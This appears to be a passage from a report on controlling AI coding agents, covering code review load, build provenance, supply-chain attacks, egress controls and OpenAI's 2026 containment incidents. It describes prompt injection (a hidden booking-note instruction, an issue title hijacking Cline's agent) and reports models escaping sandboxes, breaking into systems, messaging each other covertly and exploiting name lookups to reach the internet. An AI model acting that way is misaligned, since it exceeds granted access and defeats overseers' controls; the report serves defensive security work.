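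Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their sample, the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 towards the steady rate for human changes, about 14 per cent, by early 2026. Both findings could be true if more changes are getting a human review but each review is lighter. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their comparison of independent review reverses depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer. The booking company would learn more from its own records than from these percentages.

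### When changes outnumber reviewers

Suppose the company has 20 reviewers who can each review six changes carefully in a day, or 120 in total. If agents raise the number of incoming changes to 300 a day, 180 must wait or get a lighter check. If they wait, the backlog after a five-day week is 900 changes, which would take the whole team seven and a half days to clear even if nothing new arrived. If the reviewers instead clear all 300 every day, each must review 15 and can spend only 40 per cent as long on each change.

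Agents' changes may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code. If effort rises in proportion to the number of rounds, the team's capacity drops from 120 careful reviews to about 107. He et al. found no increase in rounds at their company, so the extra effort may not be needed everywhere.

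That company is a close real-world match for the example. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled. Over the study, the kind of review changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
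|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments each month as before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and most of the extra changes got the lighter check. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate could miss security faults and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

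### Sorting, automating and limiting

One response is to reserve careful review for the changes that could do the most harm. GitHub lets a company require approval from particular teams for changes to particular files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to login code. Such rules use up review capacity quickly. If 60 of the booking company's 300 daily changes touch payments, logins or migrations and each needs two reviewers, those changes use all 120 careful reviews.

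Sorting changes by likely damage is better supported than sorting them by how risky they look. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' merged changes that later needed a fix with those that didn't. The two groups looked almost the same at merge except for their number of commits. Within a repository, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, so a high commit count is a reasonable second trigger for careful review. File-based rules can miss indirect effects, such as a change to a shared date function that the payment code relies on.

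Automated review almost eliminates the capacity problem. Copilot usually reviews a change in less than 30 seconds, so it could review the 180 surplus changes one after another in about an hour and a half. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review, and that people should concentrate on high-stakes decisions such as architecture and security-critical code in regulated systems.

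*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports less favourable results. All the tools it tested did substantially worse than human reviewers, although they often wrote more comments. They rarely raised problems of design, maintainability or documentation, which tend to require knowledge of the project. The benchmark dates from March, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. But a reviewer built on the same model as the author may miss the same problems, so it is sensible to use a different vendor's model to review changes that no person will read.

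Limits on submissions have the least evidence, since none of these studies tested one. A cap of 120 changes a day would stop the review queue from growing, but the remaining work would wait with the developers, or agents would put more into each pull request. Larger changes are merged less often, according to work summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, so a cap on the number of changes would also need a cap on their size. A gentler limit would admit a change to the queue only after it has passed its tests and a search has found no duplicates. Failed tests and duplication are two common reasons for rejection, and neither check takes reviewers' time.

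The booking company could combine all three. Suppose the tests and the duplicate search remove 40 of the 300 changes, and 50 of the rest touch sensitive files and get two human reviewers each. That leaves 210 changes for automated review and 20 careful reviews to spare. The company could use those 20 reviews a day to check a random sample of the changes the automated reviewer has passed, which comes to 100 a week. If 3 per cent of the passed changes contained a serious fault, a week's sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, though the human reviewer would still have to recognise it.

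## Controls on builds, packages and releases

Merging a change does not release it to customers. At the booking company, a build machine copies the shared branch, downloads the outside packages the code depends on, and builds a container image, a file that holds the program and whatever it needs to run. The company stores the image, and its servers later fetch and start it. The merge gate examines only the source code, so anyone who can alter the software during these later stages can do so without a reviewer's approval.

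Deployment, when servers start running a new image, is a good place for another enforcement point. All four of the company's routes to changed code end there, as does the migration route to production data, so a check at deployment would cover five of the 12 routes. It would be a chokepoint for changes to the product, provided nobody can log in to a server and edit the program in place. But inspecting a finished image doesn't reveal which source code and packages went into it, so the check depends on evidence from the earlier stages.

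### Builds, packages and publishing rights

An isolated build runs in an environment that developers and other builds cannot alter. Builds need this isolation because they run code, including tests, project scripts and the installers that come with downloaded packages. If the booking company lets Codex experiment on the build machine, or keeps files there between jobs, an agent could change the product without opening a pull request.

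The company can also pin its dependencies, which means recording exactly which release of each outside package the build should use. A version number is a weak pin if the publisher can later attach it to different content. A hash, which is a short value calculated from a file's contents, is stronger because it changes if anyone alters the file. But it doesn't help if the team pins a release that is already bad. The update bot proposes new pins, so a malicious release can still arrive as an ordinary pull request.

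Publishing rights determine who can release a package for others to install. The main public registries are npm for JavaScript packages and PyPI for Python. Maintainers have traditionally uploaded releases with a long-lived token, and anyone who copies the token can publish from any computer, without the project's reviews, tests or build. Both registries now also support trusted publishing, as Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, a study of the records that registries keep about releases. The project registers an automated workflow, which publishes using a short-lived identity, so there is no stored token to steal. npm's staged publishing also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. The booking company publishes no packages, so its equivalent is permission to write to the image store.

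### Provenance

Provenance is a record of how software was built. Its most common format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA provenance identifies the builder and records the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and hashes of the dependencies. It uses the attestation format of in-toto, a framework for signed statements about the steps in making software. An in-toto attestation includes the hash of the file it describes, so nobody can pass off one file's provenance as another's. A project can also use an in-toto layout to specify who may perform each step.

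Provenance is only as trustworthy as the system that writes it. SLSA's *Build* therefore defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the build happened, which may be unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit, but is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Prevents tampering after the build |
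| L3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Prevents tampering during the build |

From L2 upwards, whoever uses the software has to verify that the provenance is authentic. L3 protects the key that signs provenance, but not necessarily other secrets. If a project gives its build script a publishing token, the script can still leak it.

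Signing software used to require a long-lived key that someone had to guard. Sigstore, a signing system for open-source projects, instead issues a short-lived certificate tied to the identity of the person or workflow that signs, and records the signature in a public log. For a GitHub workflow, the certificate lists the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag the workflow ran from.

Suppose the booking company builds an image after merging Claude's fix for the duplicate bookings. The provenance would list the company's build service, the repository, the commit and the image's hash. An engineer could use this record to trace a fault in production back to Claude's pull request.

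### A deployment check at Google

Google built its own check, which influenced SLSA. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how it worked in May 2024. Borg is the system that runs programs, or jobs, across Google's machines, and each job runs under a service identity, an account that determines which data it can reach. A change goes through five steps:

1. An engineer other than the author reviews the change, which then joins Google's central code repository.
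2. An isolated build system compiles the program and signs a certificate that lists its sources, dependencies, build parameters and output hashes.
3. A person or an automated service asks Borg to run the program under a particular service identity.
4. Borg's central controller asks Binary Authorization whether the job meets the policy for that identity. By default, Google must be able to trace the program to readable source code, and both the code and the configuration must come from the repository.
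5. If the job complies, the controller issues the certificate with which the job proves its identity to other services. Otherwise Borg refuses to start it, even if whoever made the request normally has permission to deploy.

Binary Authorization is the decision point here, and the controller is the enforcement point. Tying the check to the certificate makes the check harder to bypass, because a program started another way has no certificate and other services can refuse to give it data.

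The policy is attached to the service identity rather than the code, so the same program can run under looser rules in a test environment with no sensitive data. Changing a policy requires a code review, which makes it harder for one administrator to loosen a rule, deploy something and then restore the rule.

Google lets a developer override Binary Authorization in an emergency, or if it stops working, by setting a flag and writing a justification. The system logs the job with a snapshot of its code, and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Another process checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that don't meet the current policy, but doesn't stop the jobs. A few services have approved exemptions, and services without sensitive data can turn the check off.

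Requiring that code come from the repository does not guarantee that it was reviewed. Google says only that submission there "generally implies" a review. If the booking company required only that an image come from the shared branch, the check would reject an image that Codex built on a laptop but accept one built from code that an administrator pushed directly to the branch. The company would also have to require evidence of the review. Version 1.2 of SLSA has separate tracks for source code and builds.

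Outside packages leave a larger gap. Google acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls for every change outside developers make to the open-source code it uses. The check can confirm that a build used a particular package, but not that anyone examined the package.

Smaller companies can buy or build something similar. Google Cloud sells a version in which each step, such as the build or a security scan, produces a signed attestation that the service verifies at deployment. Engineers at the payments company Block added a check to Kubernetes, which doesn't verify by itself who built or signed an image. Google found adoption easier because most of its teams already shared one repository, one build system and one deployment system. A company with several of each would have to connect them all, or some software could be deployed unchecked.

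### SolarWinds and xz Utils

In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, attackers added a backdoor to Orion, the company's network monitoring program, during the build. CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners described the attackers as likely Russian. The attackers placed a tool in Orion's build environment. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, this tool inserted the backdoor into builds that the company released between March and June 2020, and the attackers never modified the source code repository. Reviewing the source code would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

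The update also carried a valid digital signature, according to Secmons' *SolarWinds Supply Chain Breach*, because SolarWinds signed the program after the attackers had altered it. Provenance from the same build system might not have helped either, since it could have listed the correct source commit alongside the hash of the infected program. Because the attack went through the build environment, the relevant controls were a hardened build of the kind L3 requires or a second build elsewhere for comparison. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results.

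The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own network, about nine months after the first infected release. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers broke into fewer than 100. The company has an interest in a low figure, but CISA and its partners also reported a number much smaller than 18,000.

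The xz Utils case involved someone the project trusted. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that its last two releases contained a backdoor. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the line that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributors download and build.

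Freund thought it more likely that the person who committed the files was directly involved than that someone had broken into that person's computer. In a reply on the same mailing list, Liguori (2024) concluded that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key. Approval and signing therefore offered no protection, since the attacker could apparently provide both. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the activating line, and building directly from the repository would have left it out, although a determined maintainer could later have committed that line to the repository as well.

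Freund found the backdoor because remote logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. By then, the backdoored releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux systems.

### tj-actions and the Amazon Q extension

Many projects add ready-made steps, called GitHub Actions, to the workflows that test and build their code. One of these, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files changed in a pull request. In March 2025, attackers moved its version labels to a malicious commit that printed workflows' secrets in their logs, which anyone could read if the project was public. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, the attack affected labels from v1 to v45.0.7.

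The projects that used the action had no change to review. Their workflow files still requested the same label, which now led to different code, so their merge gates did not check the new code. Pinning the action to the hash of an earlier commit would have kept the old code in use. According to GitHub's advisory, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the attack affected over 23,000 repositories. That is the number of projects that used the action, not all of which leaked secrets.

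The attackers had probably come in through another action. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) identifies reviewdog/action-setup as the possible entry point. Wiz's *The compromised version of tj-actions/changed-files* explains that tj-actions gave an access token to a step that used reviewdog. Pinning a direct dependency may therefore not be enough if that dependency loads others by label. StepSecurity, which monitors workflows, detected the attack when one of them made an unexpected outbound connection. Restricting the build's downloads might have blocked that connection.

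Four months later, an attacker added malicious code to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, an AI coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

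The code never ran because the attacker made a syntax error, not because a control stopped it. A token without write permission would have stopped the commit, and a branch rule requiring a second person to approve changes from every account could have kept it out of the release. Checking provenance alone could not have kept it out, because the extension did come from the official repository and build. The first version of the bulletin credited security researchers with reporting the change.

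### Nx and Cline

Nx is a set of tools for managing large code projects, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of its packages on npm. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's Juri Strumpflohner traces the attack to a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests but also executed commands hidden in them. The commands ran with the repository's permissions, which allowed the attacker to reach the publishing workflow and steal its npm token.

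Nx required reviews for all pull requests, but the attacker only had to open one to trigger the vulnerable workflow. The team had tried to remove that workflow four days before the malicious releases, but the vulnerable version remained accessible, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. A dangerous workflow can therefore remain available on an old branch after someone fixes it on the main branch.

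npm accepted the stolen token, and 19 malicious versions of eight packages stayed online for about four hours. A user raised the alarm on GitHub about two hours after the first of them appeared. The malicious packages searched users' machines for sensitive data, and Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports that over 2,000 unique secrets leaked in the first phase. They also tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini on those machines.

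The Nx team knew the packages hadn't come from its build because they lacked provenance. But npm doesn't block packages without it, so users installed them. Nx has since moved to trusted publishing and requires a person to approve each release with a second factor. The approval matters because the attacker had run a modified script inside the real publishing workflow. With trusted publishing alone, such a script might have been able to publish under the project's own identity, unless the registry or users also checked which branch the release came from.

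The February 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, was similar, except that the attacker apparently got in through an AI agent that Cline's developers used to sort issues reported by users. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release was identical to the previous one except for an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. OpenClaw isn't malicious, but users hadn't agreed to install it.

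The advisory doesn't explain how the attacker got the token. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports that the issue workflow and the nightly release workflow shared a cache of downloaded packages. An attacker who used prompt injection to take control of the issue workflow could plant code in the cache, and the release workflow, which held the publishing token, would later load that code. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a similar account, in which the agent treated an issue's title as an instruction. The advisory reports the stolen token, but the evidence linking it to the AI agent comes from these outside accounts.

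Strictly separating the two workflows would have closed this route, and L3 requires that separation even for builds in the same project. David C's rule that a model should have only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing also supports separating them. Anyone on the internet can write an issue title, so the agent that read it should not have been able to change anything that a release would use.

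Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* concluded from the release's metadata that Cline already had a trusted-publishing process, which the old token bypassed. A project that adopts trusted publishing should therefore also revoke its tokens and turn on npm's setting that refuses token-based uploads. Endor Labs' automated monitoring detected the release, though the company credits the researcher Adnan Khan with the first report. Developers downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it, according to the account LWN quotes.

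| Case | Where the harm entered | What it passed | Control on its route | How someone noticed | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build environment | Source review and the company's signature | Hardened build, or comparison of separate builds | Investigation of a customer's break-in | Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it; fewer than 100 hacked |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Test files and release archives | A trusted maintainer's approval and signing key | Comparison of the archive with the repository | Slow logins | No count; mostly pre-release Linux systems |
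| tj-actions, March 2025 | Version labels moved to a malicious commit | Users' merge gates, which had no change to check | Pin to a commit hash | Unexpected outbound connection | Over 23,000 repositories |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Commit made with an overly powerful token | Automatic release process | Narrower token, or required review | Report from researchers | One version, whose malicious code failed to run |
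| Nx, August 2025 | Workflow that executed pull request titles | npm's check of the token | Approved publishing workflow only | User's report on GitHub | 19 versions of 8 packages, for 4 hours |
| Cline, February 2026 | Apparently an issue title that an AI agent read | npm's check of the token | Separate workflows, and no token uploads | Researcher's report and automated monitoring | About 4,000 downloads in 8 hours |

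These six cases show that such routes exist, but not how often attackers use them or how often controls fail, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and documented. Public reports usually omit attacks that a control stopped and cannot include those that nobody has found.

### Would a provenance rule have stopped the attacks?

Santos-Grueiro tested what happens when users refuse packages with missing evidence. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional rule that blocks a release if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release. In the version tested, a trusted publisher ranks above provenance, which ranks above no evidence. Santos-Grueiro applied the rule to reconstructions of 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and included 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of the releases, including all eight Nx releases in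 the sample.

The other 24 belonged to packages that had never had such evidence, so nothing was missing. The attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 past the rule, because pnpm checks only whether evidence is present. In 13 cases, provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough. The booking company should therefore require provenance that names the expected repository and build service for its own images and, where possible, for packages.

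A wider survey of npm malware reports suggests few packages are ready for such a rule. Of 1,654 packages that attackers had targeted, 289 (17.5 per cent) had provenance or a trusted publisher beforehand. This share depends heavily on a few large campaigns, and Santos-Grueiro gives a 95 per cent interval of 6.5 to 43.9 per cent. He also says his counts don't provide rates for a whole registry.

The rule can also block legitimate updates. It prevented installation of the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and a single release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of those failures. That release was a security fix for an older version of a widely used package, and a maintainer had published it by hand without provenance. In the registry's records, it looked the same as a release by someone with a stolen password.

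Delaying new releases was more effective in these reconstructions. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. The Nx and Cline releases also disappeared within a day. The company could apply this delay to the update bot's pull requests, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The delay works only if somebody else finds the problem first, so it would not have helped against the SolarWinds backdoor, which went undetected for months.

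Another way to test a package is to rebuild it from its public source and compare the result with the published version. SolarWinds can do this with its own products because it has the source and the build instructions, which outsiders often lack. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, studied 34,005 packages from four public registries, using only information available to outsiders. Depending on the registry, 53 to 87 per cent of completed rebuilds matched the published package, even when the comparison ignored differences that don't affect the code.

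Most mismatches had ordinary causes, such as unrecorded tool versions or files that the original build generated. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack, and blocking every mismatch would reject many harmless packages. Provenance could help by recording the source and the build process, but Solarin and colleagues found that only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages had it, depending on the registry.

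### What valid provenance leaves open

Provenance shows how a piece of software was built, not whether it is harmless. If a reviewer at the booking company misreads and approves a migration that deletes the wrong bookings, the build service will produce accurate provenance for it, and the deployment check will let it through. The same would happen with malicious code that a trusted maintainer wrote, reviewed and signed.

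Attackers can also use the approved process. Santos-Grueiro's survey found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. pnpm's rule flagged none of them. Refusing uploads by token would have stopped the 20 of 41 reconstructed releases that attackers had published with only a stolen token, but none of the other 21, for which they had taken over a maintainer's account.

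The company can still limit what harmful software does after it passes these checks. SolarWinds reports that some customers installed the infected version of Orion on servers without internet access. The backdoor could not contact the attackers from there, so it did those customers no harm.

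## Controls at the network edge

A limit on outgoing connections protected those SolarWinds customers before anyone had detected the backdoor. Egress control sets such limits deliberately, with rules about which outside addresses a machine or network may contact. Four of the booking company's 12 routes, including package downloads and human uploads, pass through the network edge. An agent's own sandbox can restrict connections too, but a rule at the edge also applies to agents that nobody has configured.

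### How an outgoing request passes the edge

Suppose the hidden instruction in a booking note persuades Codex to send the customer table to an outside website. A company with a full set of egress controls could stop or examine the request at five points:

1. **Default deny.** A firewall, which filters traffic between networks, drops every outgoing connection that no rule permits. Codex's script cannot connect to the website directly.
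2. **Name lookup.** To reach a site by name, a program first asks a server called a resolver for the site's numerical address. The company permits only its own resolver, which refuses names that are not on a list.
3. **Proxy.** The firewall accepts outgoing web traffic only from a proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of other machines. The script has to send its request there, and the proxy can require a login.
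4. **Allowed addresses.** The proxy compares the destination with a list for that agent or machine. The website isn't on the list, so the proxy refuses the request and logs it.
5. **Decryption.** This step is optional and matters when the destination is on the list. The proxy presents its own certificate, which the company has set its machines to trust, so it can decrypt the request, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on.

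| Control | Information it can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Default deny | Source, destination and volume of traffic | The agent behind the connection, and the content |
| Name lookup | The name a machine asks for | Connections straight to a numerical address |
| Proxy | The site's name and, with a login, the caller's identity | Traffic that isn't web traffic, which the firewall has to stop |
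| Allowed addresses | Whether the destination is on the list | What the agent does once it gets there |
| Decryption | The whole request, including any data in it | Data that a program encrypted or reworded beforehand |

Name lookups are an easily overlooked way for data to leave a network, even if the company blocks outgoing connections. The name can contain data, and the resolver may forward the query to a server that a stranger runs. NVIDIA therefore recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers. It also recommends narrow lists of permitted addresses, which spare users from constant approval requests, and a central list of forbidden addresses that users cannot override.

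With decryption, the company could let Codex download from a code-hosting site but not upload to it. But the proxy would then handle everyone's traffic in readable form, including passwords, which would make it as attractive a target as the credential broker. Some programs also reject the proxy's certificate, so the company would have to exempt them or do without them. In the NIST publication on zero trust, Rose and colleagues accept that much of a network's traffic may be unreadable and suggest looking for attacks in the details that encryption leaves visible, such as source and destination addresses.

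A limit on how much data a machine can send doesn't require decrypting its traffic. If the customer table is 40 megabytes and Codex's machine may send one megabyte a day to outside services, copying the whole table would take 40 days. The same limit wouldn't stop a database password from being sent out, because a password is only a few bytes long.

### The argument against perimeters

Companies have also long used the network edge to separate trusted insiders from everyone else. In *BeyondCorp* (2014), Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer of Google argued that this arrangement fails once an attacker gets in, because the attacker can then reach the company's systems fairly easily. The edge was also becoming harder to defend as staff worked from mobile devices and companies moved their applications to cloud services. Google decided to put its internal applications on the public internet behind an access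 proxy. An employee's access depended on who they were and which device they were using, and connecting from a Google office gave them no extra rights.

Six years later, Rose and colleagues made a similar case to US government agencies. They agreed that firewalls at the edge help block attackers from the internet, but said they are less useful against attacks from inside the network and don't protect people working outside it. The weakness against inside attacks also applies to misdirected agents, since they are already in the network.

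This is a good argument against trusting a request because of where it comes from, but not against limiting what can leave the network. The booking company can make Codex prove its identity to the database and also block Codex's machine from contacting unlisted addresses. The second rule is consistent with the zero-trust assumption that something inside may already be compromised, because it restricts where stolen data can go without making any internal request more acceptable. In practice, though, a company with a strict edge may put off fixing a database that accepts every caller on the internal network.

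*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the network "the natural place" to enforce privacy and security controls on agents. One objection is the end-to-end argument (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), which holds that a function belongs at the endpoints of a network if only the endpoints can perform it completely and correctly. Tran and colleagues reply that the endpoint here is the agent, and that nobody can rely on a manipulated agent to block its own leaks.

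The reply is a sound objection to leaving the decision to the model, but a weaker one to a check at the database, which is also an endpoint. The agent does not control the database, and the database handles the actual records rather than an encrypted stream.

### A checkpoint beside each agent

Tran and colleagues propose placing a separate program, called a sidecar, next to each agent. The sidecar intercepts the agent's tool calls, file access, messages to other agents and outside connections. A central control plane, which the agents cannot alter, holds the company's policy and distributes it to the sidecars. The company writes its rules only once, as with any shared decision point.

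Suppose Codex wants to send an error log to an outside debugging service that the company has approved. The design would handle the request like this:

1. The sidecar holds the request and looks for a capability. An agent may send nothing by default, so each task needs a revocable permission that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose.
2. A classifier chooses the kind of check. Clear cases go to an engine that applies fixed rules, such as a list of destinations. This log contains customers' names, so it goes to a second engine that considers context.
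3. The second engine gathers the developer's request, the current task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions, and compares the transfer with the policy.
4. The sidecar allows the transfer, refuses it, removes the names or asks a person to decide, and it records the result.

The rules about context draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a transfer of information is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender and recipient, whom the information is about, its type, and the terms under which it is shared. For example, medical details may be appropriate to send to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service, and a list of addresses cannot express that difference.

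The paper offers a reference design and reports no implementation or tests, so it gives no figures for how many leaks the sidecars would stop, how much legitimate work they would block or how long they would take. It acknowledges that fixed rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but cannot stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. The second engine is meant to prevent such oversharing, but some of its information comes from the agent, so an attacker who has manipulated the agent may be able to get a forbidden transfer approved.

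Tran and colleagues criticise earlier defences for leaving privacy judgements to a model, because that makes enforcement probabilistic. But their own control plane distributes a list of approved models for judging context. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, which reduces the problem, but the difficult cases still seem to depend on a model.

The sidecars filter only what agents send. Filtering what agents receive might catch the instruction in the booking note before Codex reads it, but the researchers consider this much harder because a malicious sender can avoid any channel the sidecar can inspect. A script that opens its own connection bypasses a sidecar just as it bypasses a tool gateway, so the company would still need a firewall that accepts outgoing traffic only from sidecars.

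### Routes the edge does not control

As the inventory showed, controls at the network edge don't limit what an agent in a vendor's cloud sends out. Running the agent on a company laptop solves only part of this. If the vendor hosts the model, as with Codex, the agent has to send the model the code and records it is working on, and the company can't block that connection without stopping the agent. A laptop at home is also outside the office firewall, so the inventory's ticks for the network edge apply to it only if it has to send its traffic through the company's proxy.

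A second gap is that agents can send data out through permitted services. Agents need code-hosting sites, file stores and messaging services for ordinary work, and most of these accept uploads. They also serve many customers from the same address, so the company can't use an address list to allow its own account and block a stranger's. With some services, the company can use a decrypting proxy to restrict logins to its own accounts. Where that isn't possible, it can copy what its agents need to an internal server and take the outside service off the list.

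Actions that stay within the network don't reach the edge. If the booking company runs its own database, Codex can delete every booking without sending anything outside the network. Dividing the network into segments, each with its own firewall, gives the company some control over internal traffic. But a firewall between Codex's machine and the database usually can't distinguish a query from a deletion, so the company should still control deletions at the gateway or the database.

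Agents built into business software may be the hardest to notice. For example, a company's vendor-hosted customer-support system might gain an assistant that reads complaints and sends replies. The complaints are already on the vendor's servers. Staff open the system in a browser, and the traffic at the edge looks much the same whether a person or the assistant wrote the reply. The assistant may also have an OAuth grant, a standing permission to use another service, such as the company's email, on someone's behalf. The two vendors then exchange data directly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to include OAuth grants when assessing the damage an agent could do, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The company can limit such an agent through the vendor's settings and by narrowing or revoking its grants.

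### OpenAI's containment failures

OpenAI's research systems had much stricter isolation than most companies could use, but its models still got out twice in 2026. The first time, in July, models in an internal test of cybersecurity skills got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they went through an internal service for fetching software packages. The agents also used this service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Keeping an internal copy of outside packages is a sensible way to shorten the list of allowed addresses, but the server that holds it needs protection as part of the barrier.

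In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new requirement that breaking into one job or supporting service should not, by itself, give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also began removing shared services that might be vulnerable.

The second escape came on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access. An agent on a training task that involved searching exploited a fault in the name-lookup settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the existing kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation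 of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

OpenAI then ended all live internet access in this kind of training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company described its new arrangements in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's account of that document, a sandbox limits what the model may use, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster cuts it off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models continually attack these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically.

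OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that replaces the kill switch. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also fails closed, stopping output if the system itself goes down. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those servers briefly store the result of an earlier permission check. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about such stored results in 1975, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

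If an automatic halt had followed the September alert, the incident would have lasted less than 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Nearly all of those 16 minutes passed before monitoring detected it. A fast halt can therefore shorten long incidents, but it cannot replace a barrier that prevents the action, because the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. Halting the model's output also may not stop a script the model has already started.

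These protections need a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much as the model activity it covered. Full isolation is practical only while a model can do its work offline. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their jobs, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. The booking company's agents are in this riskier position from their first day, because they are useful only if they can reach the company's systems.

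### How much network an agent needs

The NCSC's interim advice, published on 20 August 2026 and to be replaced by formal guidance, starts with how much autonomy a system needs. According to digit.fyi, the NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox that controls which local and network resources they can reach, and that the most robust choice for especially risky work is a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. For other work, the NCSC recommends denying connections by default where possible and allowing only necessary ones, through an allowlist or a service-aware proxy.

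According to Mascellino, the NCSC also tells organisations not to rely only on the safeguards in a model or agent framework, and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the technical controls around them. Organisations should be able to halt an agent at once, if necessary by cutting both its network access and its connection to the model. Cutting both would block the network activity of a script that is still running after the model has stopped.

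US agencies gave similar advice in October to companies that test advanced models. Their voluntary guidance covers the software around the model, the host machine and the network, and cautions against relying solely on other AI systems to restrain the model being tested, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported that models had escaped test environments and broken into real organisations' systems.

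An agent whose model runs on a vendor's servers can still work in a disconnected environment if, as the NCSC advises, its commands run separately from the service that runs the model. The booking company could allow the software that communicates with the model only its connection to the model, and have it pass commands to a sandbox with no network access. Codex could then write and test its repair script there on a copy of the bookings with invented customer details. An instruction hidden in a booking note might still corrupt the script, but nothing in the sandbox could send data to an outside address, and a colleague could read the script before it ran on the real database.

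## Tracing an action to someone who answers for it

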